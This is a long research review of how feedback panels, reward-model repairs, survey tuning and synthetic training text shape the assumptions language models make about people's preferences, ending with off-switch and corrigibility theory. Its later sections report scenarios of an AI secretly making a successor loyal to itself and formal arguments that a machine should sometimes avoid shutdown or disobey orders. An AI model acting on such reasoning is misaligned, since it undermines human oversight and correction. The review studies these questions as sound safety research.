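Here π_i is person i's chance of being drawn and L_i is the average DPO loss on that person's comparisons. Because L_i is an average, making 500 comparisons instead of 20 gives a person no extra weight. Sana and colleagues prove that this loss equals the average of the hard version's loss over all the panels the lottery could draw.

They trained base Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and compared four sets of training data. They judged the models against 75 rules that members of the US public had drawn up in a separate project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each rule and ranked the models' answers five times. At the largest size, the model trained on the hard panel beat the model trained on all of PRISM 61.8 per cent of the time, and beat the model trained on PRISM's own representative US sample 57.6 per cent of the time.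 The model trained on the soft version beat the full PRISM model only 52.0 per cent of the time. The order was the same at all three sizes.

These gains are hard to attribute to representation. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the US part of PRISM and 27 in the British part, yet the panel did better than the 230 people in the US sample. Most of the gain also disappeared in the soft version, which should gain about as much as a typical hard panel because its loss is the average over such panels.

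Repetition could also explain the results. Every model got the same number of training steps, so the 8-billion-parameter model trained on each of the hard panel's comparisons about 20 times, each of the US sample's about 12 times and each comparison in full PRISM twice. The order of the results follows the amount of repetition. The researchers retrained the models on the two smaller sets for fewer steps, until the weights had moved as far as with full PRISM, and the order held. But the models had still trained on the panel's data about 12 times and the US sample's about 7 times.

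The researchers also describe giving each person equal weight only for the two panel versions, so the soft version's small lead over full PRISM could come from that rather than from the demographic weights. The hard result rests on a single draw of 145 people. The reported margins of error cover variation in the rankings but not differences between panels, and Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 people vary a great deal. To separate these causes, one could draw several panels, some by lot and some at random, and train on each for the same number of passes.

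### Repairing the reward model

Developers who can't change who gave the feedback can try to repair the reward model instead. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) compared how often nine reward models ranked a pair of answers the same way as PRISM participants from different groups. The gap between the best-matched and worst-matched religious groups was 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. For gender, the gap was 1 to 6 points.

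When there are many groups, the widest gap between them can be large by chance, because small groups are more likely to have extreme averages. For example, one model's 10-point gap between religions was not statistically significant. Still, most models had significant gaps for religion, ethnicity and location. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) also found significant differences between groups in every reward model it tested.

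For the repair, Li and colleagues had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions in the role of different groups. They then trained each reward model to give paired answers the same score, by minimising

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb E\big[(r(x,a_1)-r(x,a_2))^2\big]+\lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

The left term is the squared difference between the scores of two groups' answers, a₁ and a₂. The right term penalises moving the model's weights θ away from their starting values θ₀, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

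Averaged over nine attributes, the gap in agreement fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points for a small Gemma reward model and from 5.5 to 3.1 for a small Llama one. But both models became worse at picking the better answer on four standard tests, with Gemma losing 3 to 6 points on each and Llama 5 to 11. The researchers tried several values of λ on the test questions and reported the best, so the reported gains are probably somewhat too high. Some of the narrowing came from the models agreeing less with groups they had matched well.

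Equal rewards leave the starting model's odds unchanged, so even a perfect correction would only stop the reward from adding to a skew, not remove one the starting model already has.

The loss of accuracy may be avoidable. The most accurate reward models in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* also had the smallest gaps between groups. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) adds a constraint to the original training that requires the model to rank answers correctly at the same rate for every group. This method needs demographic data on the annotators or a classifier to predict it, and developers now publish almost nothing about annotators' backgrounds.

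A reward model's scores can also depend on the person described in the prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) kept an answer fixed and changed only the race or sex in the prompt, and a reward model built on Qwen3 scored the same answer higher when the person was white or male. This bonus does not affect tuning, because adding the same amount to every answer to a prompt cancels out in the formula. The paper also found that the reward model gives higher scores to answers tailored to the prompt's wording, and this bias does affect tuning. Tuning on the model's scores therefore encourages an assistant to give different answers to people who differ only in race or sex, and more varied annotators would not necessarily correct that.

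### Protecting the worst-off group

Pooling feedback amounts to adding up people's preferences, and there are other ways to combine them. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of welfare functions with a setting α for how much inequality matters:

$$w_\alpha=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

Here u_i is how much person i values an answer. At α = 0 the result is the ordinary average, at α = 1 it is defined as the geometric mean, and as α grows it approaches the value for the worst-off person. Suppose seven people in ten value "take the job" at 10 and three value it at 1, while everyone values "talk to your family" at 6. "Take the job" has the higher average, 7.3 to 6. "Talk to your family" has the higher geometric mean, 6 to 5.0, and the higher value for the worst-off person, 6 to 1.

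Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the last of these rules to groups. They first prove that a single pooled reward has to misrepresent a distinctive group u by at least

$$\lVert\phi^*-\phi_u^*\rVert\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

where φ* and φ*_u are the parameters of the pooled reward and of the group's own reward, η_u is the group's share of the feedback, ε measures how far its preferences stand apart from the others', and D limits the size of the features the reward uses. Raising a group's share from 10 to 50 per cent cuts the minimum error by less than half, from 0.9 to 0.5 times ε/4D. Recruiting more members of a minority therefore helps, but the error disappears only when nobody else is in the pool.

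Their remedy first groups annotators who make similar choices, without using demographic data, and trains one reward model per group. It then repeatedly finds the group the assistant serves worst and updates the assistant to raise that group's reward.

In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated the annotators and judged the results. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each tuned model won against Tulu 2, the open 7-billion-parameter model it started from. Each entry lists the figure for group A first, then group B.

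| Pair of simulated groups | One reward, 10 of A to 1 of B | One reward, equal numbers | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 57.5 / 60.0 |
| P2 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 |
| P3 | 56.0 / 45.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 57.8 / 55.6 |

When group B was a small minority, tuning made the model worse for that group. Equal numbers reversed most of this decline in two of the three cases, with almost no loss for group A. MaxMin added between 2 and 8 points for group B. It learned from clusters of the same size, so its results should be compared with the middle column. The test used only 50 prompts, so the smaller differences could be noise.

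The method does not appear to make answers worse for the majority, but this may depend on the preferences chosen. In a smaller experiment with film reviews, 80 per cent of the simulated people wanted positive reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. A review can be both, so the model could satisfy both groups once it took the minority into account. In the eldest child's case, one group wants "take the job" and the other wants "stay", so an answer that is better for one group has to be worse for the other unless both would accept a compromise.

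MaxMin also requires several reward models and a more complicated training run, which *MPO* (2025) describes as expensive and unstable. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid the reward models by adapting DPO. (They abbreviate their method to GRPO, but it is unrelated to the reinforcement learning method of that name in Liu and colleagues' experiments.) The objective is

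$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\alpha}\;\sum_{g}\alpha_g\,\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal D_g)$$

where 𝒟_g is group g's data and the weights α_g add up to one. After each example, the algorithm multiplies that group's weight by a factor that grows with the model's loss on the example, rescales the weights, and then updates the model in proportion to them. With two equal groups, losses of 0.9 and 0.3 and a step size of 0.1, ten examples from each would move the weights from 50–50 to 77–23. Training then concentrates on the group the model fits worst until its loss falls.

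Ramesh and colleagues report better results for the worst-served groups on data from global opinion surveys, but warn that average performance may fall. Their method also names the group in each prompt, so it produces a steerable model, one that adapts its answers to the group named. A user who doesn't mention a country or a faith would gain little from it.

Both methods have trouble when a group's ratings are noisy. If a group's members choose almost at random, no model can predict their ratings well, and the loss on that group stays high however much weight it gets. The group-robust algorithm would keep raising that weight even though there is little to learn. Many of PRISM's repeated ratings were inconsistent, so developers would need to check how predictable each group's ratings are before treating a high loss as a sign of neglect.

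### Asking the public to write the rules

Public input can also go into written principles, which a model then applies when it judges answers. The 75 rules in Sana and colleagues' test come from the best-known attempt, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 US adults, broadly representative in age, gender, income and region, proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. Participants cast fewer than 40 votes each on average, so most judged only a small part of the list, and the rules did not come from a debate in which everyone considered every one.

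Written rules let participants ask for something that none of the candidate answers contains, so the annotator who wanted the assistant to suggest a family discussion could propose that as a rule. But people's general statements are a weak guide to what they choose. In PRISM, the qualities that participants called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring particular answers. Nearly everyone rated factual accuracy as important, and qualities like it averaged near 90 out of 100. Participants disagreed widely about whether an assistant should reflect their values, which averaged 54. A list of rules that most people endorse will therefore tend to include many about accuracy and few about the subjects where people differ.

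How people take part can also change the outcome. Kirk and colleagues note that people who discuss a question as a group may reach different conclusions from people who answer alone. Xu and colleagues suggest borrowing from courts, which issue one binding decision and record the dissents. A developer who needs a single rule could then keep the minority's reasons for later revisions.

The model tuned on the public's list showed lower social bias, so such rules can change a model, but this is not evidence about the Claude that people use. In August 2025, OpenAI consulted the public on its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. A consultation changes a deployed assistant only if the company adopts what people asked for and then trains the model to follow it. To check whether this happened, outsiders would need to know which rules came from the public and have answers to the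 same questions from the models before and after. The other remedies have not been shown to change a deployed assistant either. Sana's and Chakraborty's teams trained only open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and Li's team repaired only models of the same kind.

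## Can training text be composed to broaden or correct the assumptions?

Panels, weights and public rules change how people or programs judge a model's answers. Developers can also change the text a model learns from, at any stage from pretraining to instruction tuning. They might do this to move a default, for example from telling the eldest child to take the job to telling them to stay, or to widen it, so that the model treats both as things a person could want. Most experiments so far have moved defaults, and some that aimed to represent more cultures left the models giving fewer distinct answers.

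### Eighty answers written by hand

Very little text can change a model's defaults. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) chose eight sensitive categories and wrote down the position they wanted OpenAI's GPT-3 to take on each. For example, on human characteristics, they wanted it to treat beauty and likeability as subjective and to oppose unhealthy standards for them. They wrote 80 questions, 70 on broad topics such as history and technology and 10 on categories where the model had done badly. A professional writer answered each in 40 to 340 words.

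The researchers tuned versions of GPT-3 with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on these 80 answers. They also tuned control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, to test whether good prose alone explained the results. Three raters scored how well each model's answers matched the intended position, without knowing which model had written them. The models tuned on the 80 answers scored significantly higher in every category, and larger models gained more. On most tests of general ability, the largest tuned model scored within 1 per cent of the original.

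The raters worked from the researchers' description of the right position, so the scores show that the models adopted those positions, not that many people share them. Solaiman and Dennison acknowledge writing from an American point of view, and warn that setting positions for a large group can marginalise minorities within it. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a study of value conflicts in GPT-3, also stresses the values and experiences of everyone involved, including the engineers, writers and raters. The tuning also introduced new associations. The words the models used most often for women changed from a slur and a body part to "Independent", but also to "Tomboy".

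One of the 80 questions was "What makes a person beautiful?" The answer explains that some people look at faces, others at personality or body shape, and that standards differ between cultures and generations. A developer could use many answers like this to teach a model to describe several preferences instead of assuming one. But treating a question as a matter of personal taste is also taking a position, as an assistant does when it tells the eldest child that only they can decide.

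### Tuning on survey answers

Training answers can come from surveys instead of a researcher's idea of the right position. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* used the World Values Survey to make two open models answer more like the people they matched worst. Its 63 short profiles described people from China, the United States and Slovakia, such as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. For each profile, each model answered 100 times how important God is in that person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. The study then measured the Wasserstein distance between each model's answers and those of real respondents, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. One of the models, Bielik, is Polish, but this wave of the survey did not cover Poland, so Slovakia stood in for it.

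The five profiles that Bielik matched worst were all American, and those that Alibaba's small Qwen3 model matched worst were all Chinese. The researchers tuned each model, in less than 15 minutes, on its five groups' most common answers to between 200 and 240 other survey questions, none of them about religion. Bielik's average distance for its five profiles fell by 16.8 per cent, from 0.34 to 0.28, but Qwen3's rose by 13.9 per cent.

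The tuning that improved Bielik also made it match some other people worse. Its distance from Chinese respondents rose by 50 per cent on average, and the five profiles it matched worst after tuning were all older Chinese people. Its match with Slovaks improved by 10 per cent, although it had not trained on any Slovak answers. The average change across all 58 profiles outside the training set was not significant, so a developer who checked only that average would have missed the worse match with Chinese respondents.

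The researchers think Bielik learned something general about how Americans answer surveys. A simpler explanation is that it learned to give higher numbers. That would bring its answers closer to those of Americans, 39 per cent of whom answered 10, and further from those of Chinese respondents, 52 per cent of whom answered 1. Qwen3's results fit this explanation too. After tuning on Chinese answers, it gave even higher numbers for the Chinese profile that the researchers plotted, and its answers matched Americans' better. The study's one test question is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

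### A better match with fewer different answers

Tuning a model on survey answers can also improve its average match with respondents by making its answers more uniform. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) tuned six open models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, then had them answer as individual respondents. Their alignment score measures how closely a model's answers match the real respondent's, and their diversity score measures how much its answers differ between people from different countries.

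Alignment rose for every model after tuning, by as much as 11.9 points, but diversity fell. Diversity was 37.9 among the real respondents. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before tuning and below 11 afterward, with one version of Gemma at 0.5. Real respondents chose about 3.6 different options per question, while the tuned models chose little more than one. Leaving Americans and Australians out of the training data didn't prevent the drop in diversity, so their presence can't be the cause.

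When a model is scored on how many individuals' answers it matches, always giving the majority's answer scores higher than reproducing the group's split. In a similar test, *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) found that always choosing the most common answer to each question was 52.6 per cent accurate, about the same as GPT-4o.

Ziaei therefore measured spread separately from accuracy, as the standard deviation of a model's answers to a question divided by the standard deviation of people's answers in the same country. A score of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's. The 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 scored 1.22. Instruction tuning with Tulu 3, an openly published recipe, cut the score to 0.59 and raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. The later stages of the recipe restored almost none of the spread.

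Ziaei then tuned the DPO version of Tulu 3 on 100,000 survey answers from 12 countries. Accuracy rose from 49.7 to 57.9 per cent, and spread fell from 0.64 to 0.50. Spread was between 0.70 and 0.87 for the rich Western countries in the sample but only 0.11 for Nigeria.

Some loss of spread is inevitable in this test, because each model gave a single best guess for each person described. If the descriptions explained a quarter of the variance in people's answers, a model that correctly guessed the average answer for each description would have half the real standard deviation, since √0.25 = 0.5. A model with accurate probabilities would recover the missing spread by drawing answers at random from them. Ziaei tried this at a temperature of one, but the spread rose only from 0.50 to 0.51, so the tuned model's probabilities had become too narrow. Rewarding a smaller model for matching the distribution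 of answers reduced its spread to 0.21. Mixing the tuned model's answers with those of an untuned source raised the spread from 0.51 to 0.62 on a held-out sample, though the spread for Nigeria reached only 0.36.

Survey tuning brought the model closer to people's distributions because it moved the answers nearer to the correct part of the scale. But the untuned base model was at least as close, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.52, against 0.55 for the survey-tuned model.

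### Training on many people's answers

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tries to widen the range of a model's answers by changing what each training example contains. An ordinary instruction example pairs one prompt with one good answer, whereas a Spectrum Tuning example describes a source, such as a survey respondent, and then lists several of that source's answers in random order. The examples come from more than 40 datasets, including opinion surveys, chatbot ratings, poems and random draws of numbers. The model trains only on the answers and sees each example once.

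For the first answer, the model has only the description to go on. Suppose that 70 per cent of the people who fit it say yes, and the model gives yes a probability of q. Its average training penalty is

$$-0.7\ln q-0.3\ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.61. At q = 0.99 it is 1.39, so training penalises a model that treats the majority's answer as certain. For later answers, the model can also use what the same person has already said. The first answer therefore trains a prior over people, and the later ones train the model to update it.

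Ordinary instruction tuning uses the same kind of penalty, so the data must account for much of the difference. Models tuned on questions with one correct answer, put in the same format, matched populations' answers less well than models tuned on an equal amount of Spectrum data. Their average Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.111, compared with 0.086 for the Spectrum-tuned models (lower is better). Training only on the first answer in each example hardly affected this measure, but it made the models worse at learning from several examples.

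The team tuned base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and tested them on datasets they had not trained on. On GlobalOpinionQA, Gemma's divergence from the survey answers was 0.270 for Google's instruction-tuned version, 0.094 for the base model and 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning. In 21 comparisons with base models across seven datasets, Spectrum Tuning did better in 10, about as well in 10 and worse in one. Most of Spectrum Tuning's advantage over an ordinary assistant thus comes from starting with a base model and not narrowing its range of answers.

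The method does not produce a finished assistant. On general benchmarks, the tuned models did about as well as their base models and worse than instruction-tuned ones. In conversation, they often ignored specific requests, such as to answer in five words. The researchers suggest that developers may have to combine such a model with an ordinary assistant. The tuned model could estimate how people in the eldest child's position divide, and the assistant could use that estimate in its advice.

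### Documents about compassion for animals

Some researchers expect documents to change a model more deeply than question-and-answer examples, because the model has to extract a general idea instead of copying a style of reply. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested this with compassion for animals. Developers seldom train for this value, which makes the effect of added text easier to see. They prepared two training sets of about 2,500 items each for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one of documents, such as institutional reports, in which concern for animal welfare leads to good outcomes, and one of users' questions with compassionate answers. A language model then graded both versions' answers to 26 questions on topics such as farming, research ethics and wildlife management.

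The version trained on documents scored 76.8 per cent, and the version trained on questions and answers scored 40.4 per cent. But the documents were much longer, and instruction tuning normally trains a model only on the reply, so the first version trained on about 27 times as many tokens about compassion (5.12 million against 0.19 million). The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of format from the effect of quantity.

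The advantage did not last through further training on ordinary instruction examples unrelated to animals. After 2,500 of these examples, the scores were 47.9 and 41.7 per cent. After 5,000, they were 52.2 and 51.7 per cent, which is not a significant difference. The second version's score rose during this unrelated training, so the test probably also rewards general skill at answering questions.

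In a separate experiment, documents that described AI assistants as compassionate towards animals had a larger effect than documents about animal welfare that didn't mention AI. This suggests that developers can change an assistant's behaviour by describing the assistant in its training text. The experiment doesn't show whether the assistant's assumptions about its users change too. If someone asks for a dinner recipe, a model might suggest lentils because its own answers favour animals or because it assumes most people want to avoid meat, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

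### Text about AI in pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that models trained on many stories and articles about dangerous AI systems would be more likely to behave like those systems. They added documents about AI from the start of pretraining and tracked the effect through tuning.

In one experiment, researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and varied only the text about AI. The first model trained on ordinary text. The second trained on text from which a blocklist had removed material that discusses AI or describes intelligent machines unfavourably. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which an AI system makes a high-stakes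 choice. The AI behaves badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The test consists of 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions each. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and counted how often it chose the harmful action, which they call misaligned. They wrote synthetic documents for 2,671 scenarios and none for the other 1,503, to see whether the documents' effect would carry over to them. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices before any tuning.

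| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45 to 9 per cent partly reflects training on documents that closely resemble the test. The drop from 40 to 6 per cent on the other scenarios is better evidence of a general change, but it is not conclusive, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of scenarios and the good options may share a style that the models learned to favour.

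The researchers then gave all four models the same instruction tuning and DPO, closely following Olmo 3. With a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation) describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on documents about AI behaving well. Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about AI behaving badly also ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. This may be because examples of bad behaviour help a model represent it clearly, making it easier for later training to suppress.

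Developers can get most of the benefit without repeating pretraining. Adding synthetic documents only during midtraining, roughly the last 10 per cent of the base model's training, produced most of the improvement. A short extra stage that made up the last 1 per cent worked nearly as well. After tuning, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model trained on the documents throughout.

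The average score on seven tests of general ability fell by at most 4 percentage points, from 49 to 45 per cent, but some individual scores fell further. When the documents were included throughout pretraining, scores on two reasoning tests, ARC Easy and PIQA, fell by 11 points each. Adding the documents late avoided most of those losses but lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 6 points. Each configuration had a single training run, which took the equivalent of about 20,000 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, so chance may account for some of these differences.

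#### From AI behaviour to human preferences

This experiment by Tice and colleagues changed how models expect an AI to behave, but it did not test whose preferences the models assume, so applying its result here is an inference. The experiment with scripted Chinese news makes that inference more plausible, because there too a small amount of late pretraining text changed answers on another subject, and the change survived tuning.

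But in both experiments, the added text had only one message. To widen an assistant's assumptions, developers would need text with several messages in suitable proportions, and the model would have to keep those proportions. Ziaei's results give a reason to doubt that it would, because instruction tuning alone removed half the spread in a base model's answers. Tuning can also amplify an imbalance in the tuning examples, whatever proportions the pretraining text had.

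It is also unclear how long the effect of such text lasts. Tice and colleagues note that their tuning data dealt mostly with misuse and toxic language, not with the choices in their scenarios, so it was unlikely to override the synthetic documents. But the later examples in the animal experiment didn't concern animals either, and the advantage still disappeared. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest this happened because they added the documents after the model had been instruction-tuned. That can't be the whole explanation, since their experiment on describing AI assistants started from a base model, and ordinary instruction tuning still greatly reduced its compassion score. Quantity may matter as well. Tice's team used about 500 million synthetic tokens even in the shortest version, roughly 100 times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh, but they also did far more tuning afterwards.

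### Adding text or removing it

In Tice's experiment, the blocklist removed about 9 per cent of the pretraining text and cut misaligned choices from 45 to 31 per cent. Adding 1 per cent of new text without the blocklist cut them to 9 per cent, and doing both worked about as well. The researchers point out that the filtered model had seen almost no examples of AI systems in high-stakes situations. The added documents often show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it.

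When a view is rare, adding text also takes fewer page changes than deleting it. Suppose that of every 100 pages about dilemmas like the eldest child's, 98 favour the job and 2 favour staying, and a developer wants a split of 70 to 30 in favour of the job. Deletion alone would mean removing about 93 of the 98 pages that favour the job, along with everything else a model could learn from them. Adding 40 pages that favour staying would give the same split. Deletion also can't supply a view that is absent from the collection, and automatic filters already discard English pages from some parts of the world.

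Removal suits text whose volume exaggerates how many people hold a view, such as one script reprinted on thousands of sites. Filtering also lowered the average ability of Tice's model by only one point. But added text can create the same exaggeration. Forty new pages that all retell one family's story would overrepresent that story and teach a model little about how families differ.

### Who writes the added text?

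Six language models from five developers wrote Tice's nearly 15 million synthetic documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the animal documents from a template. Text that models write to correct a narrow assumption may contain the models' own narrow assumptions.

There is good evidence that tuned models repeat themselves. Sorensen and colleagues asked models for 100 answers to each of 22 tasks with many valid solutions. Given only a description of the task, the instruction-tuned Gemma produced about 6 distinct valid answers on average and the instruction-tuned Llama 24. After Spectrum Tuning, the two models produced about 40 and 37. A computer could check each answer to these tasks, whereas letters about family duties may vary more in wording, though not necessarily in the values they express. In the Community Alignment study, higher temperatures changed the wording of models' answers without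 reliably changing the values.

Using several models to write the documents may not help much, because in that study 21 models produced little more variety than one. The choice of writer still affects the result. With identical templates, documents by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7 per cent on the animal test, compared with 38.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3 for Grok 4 Fast. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini writes better training text because it follows instructions well. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also graded the answers, and it may have given higher scores to those that resembled its own writing. Each writer's result also comes from a single training run.

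Brazilek and Tidmarsh deliberately repeated phrases such as "welfare considerations" across documents on different subjects, because they wanted the model to associate compassion with success in every field. That method suits a single message but would work against a developer who wanted to show how people differ. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's template also credited its claims to institutions picked at random from a list, and appeals to authority proved especially effective. A model trained on such text learns invented research findings along with the intended value.

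Developers can base documents about human preferences on surveys, which report how people's preferences divide, instead of inventing findings. If 50 per cent of people in the eldest child's position would take the job, 30 per cent would stay and 20 per cent would leave it to the family, a developer could ask a model for letters in those proportions. At Tice's rate of about 2,800 documents per scenario, that would mean 1,400, 840 and 560 letters. Even in the right proportions, the letters from the smaller groups could be caricatures, as when a model answering as a Russian greatly overstated Russians' disapproval of sex outside marriage.

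People from those families would write better letters, but they could not write enough of them for pretraining. Tice's smallest dose was 500 million tokens, or roughly 375 million words. One person writing 2,000 words a day would need more than 180,000 working days to produce that much. Tuning needs much less text. Solaiman and Dennison used 80 answers, and Spectrum Tuning used about 39,000 sequences from existing datasets, many of them containing a single person's answers. At that scale, a developer could pay people to describe what they wanted in situations like the eldest child's, and use a model only to check for gaps.

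## Does a narrow assumption make an assistant less ready to ask or defer?

Better training text can improve an assistant's default assumptions about what people want, but any default will be wrong for some people. A wrong default does less harm if the assistant checks with the person before acting on it. In theory, the less sure an assistant is of what someone wants, the more reason it has to check. A narrow picture of people's preferences could therefore make an assistant wrong more often and, by making it more sure, less likely to check.

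### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot with an off switch and a person who can press it. The robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow or stop it. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot aims only for the best outcome for the person.

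If the person always chooses correctly, the robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two moves, is

$$\Delta=\min\big\{\mathbb E[U\mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\;\mathbb E[-U\mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\big\}$$

The left term is the benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off, and the right term is the harm it would risk by acting unchecked. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than either option. Waiting is better if the robot thinks the action could help or harm, and the gain shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain.

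Waiting has no penalty in this game, but real questions take time and attention, so the next example includes a penalty for asking. Suppose the eldest child gives an assistant access to their email and tells it to deal with the job offer by Friday. Accepting is worth +10 to a person of type A, who wants the job, and −30 to a person of type B, who would have stayed. Doing nothing is worth 0, and asking first subtracts 2. The table shows the average value of each move for two proportions of type A people.

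| Move | 70% type A | 95% type A |
|---|---|---|
| Accept without asking | −2 | 8 |
| Ask first | 5 | 7.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

An assistant that correctly estimates the share at 70 per cent will ask. If skewed data lead it to estimate 95 per cent, it accepts without asking, with an expected gain of 8. Its actual average gain is −2, which is 7 less than if it had asked.

The assistant stops asking once its estimate passes 93.3 per cent, because the expected harm of acting unchecked, 30(1 − p), is then less than the harm of asking. An estimate of 90 per cent would also be wrong, but it would do no damage here because the assistant would still ask. Even with a fair sample, tuning can push the estimate past the threshold by amplifying the majority. The threshold rises with the stakes. If the harm of a wrong acceptance were 300 instead of 30, the assistant would keep asking up to 99.3 per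 cent.

Making an assistant as unsure as possible would not solve this problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a designer who knows from market research how customers' preferences vary. The designer's robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches that evidence, and any more uncertainty makes it readier to defer but less useful. If 99 per cent of people were type A and the assistant assumed an even split, it would always ask and lose 1.7 on average compared with accepting, though this is much less than the 7 lost through overconfidence in this example.

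### When the person might be mistaken

A robot has less reason to defer to a person who sometimes chooses badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. They show that a robot that is certain of a person's preferences has reason to defer only if the person never makes a mistake.

Suppose people answer the assistant's question wrongly one time in ten. The assistant then stops asking once it is 89.3 per cent sure that the person is type A, rather than 93.3 per cent. A narrow prior also changes how it interprets the answer. If the person says no, the correct probability that they are type B is 79 per cent, but an assistant that started from 95 per cent type A would put it at 32 per cent. It would still obey, because wrongly accepting the job would do so much harm. If it had started from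 97 per cent, it would accept the job even though the person had said no.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies when a robot should follow orders and when it should act on its own estimate of what the person wants. The robot learns the person's preferences from a series of orders. If its model of the person is correct, acting on its best estimate is on average at least as good as obeying. It is better when the person makes mistakes, but only because the robot sometimes disobeys.

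The result changes when the model is wrong. Milli and colleagues describe each action by its features, the things a person might care about. In simulations, robots whose models lacked some of these features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still did better than the robot that always obeyed. A model of job decisions that includes pay and the cost of care but not a person's standing in the family would not easily explain why anyone turns down a job. Narrow training data could produce such a model, for instance if the candidate answers never differed in how family-centred they were.

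Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether an estimate of the person's preferences based on that order alone would have led it to the same action. It nearly always should, because almost any single order is the best choice under some set of preferences. If it often doesn't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot goes on obeying. In simulations, the test improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

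Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out an error that this test would miss. If a robot can't tell two actions apart, it may predict every order perfectly and then always carry out the worse of the two. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models to which the off-switch game belongs.)

Carey's main example is a game in which a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, and a safe action is worth 1. The person knows which case applies and tells the machine what to do. In one machine in ten, a sign error makes the loss of 50 count as a gain of 54. That machine takes the risky action whatever the person says, so 5 per cent of games end in a loss of 50. Across all games, these losses average 2.5 per game, more than the best possible outcome is worth. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty machine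 calculates a higher value for continuing. Hard-coding obedience to the command makes an average payoff of 0.9 achievable, unless the machine can avoid the situations in which the command works.

Carey argues that a wrong prior could cause the same failure. The theorems that favour deferring assume the machine has the right beliefs, and the assistant that estimated 95 per cent calculated correctly. He therefore wants shutdown to depend on a small component that engineers can verify, even if everything else is wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that maximising a single reward cannot guarantee all the standard conditions for accepting correction, and proposes separate safety rewards that take priority over the task.

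Even an assistant with correct beliefs about people's preferences may not always defer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that a machine with information the person lacks should sometimes avoid shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the machine in such models is uncertain only about which utility function a person has, and can't represent the possibility that the person has none. An eldest child who has not yet worked out how to weigh a career against their parents might not have one.

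### Do trained assistants behave this way?

A chatbot has an implicit prior and habits it learned in training, and does not calculate the value of a question before deciding whether to ask it. If it doesn't ask, the reason may have nothing to do with how certain it is.

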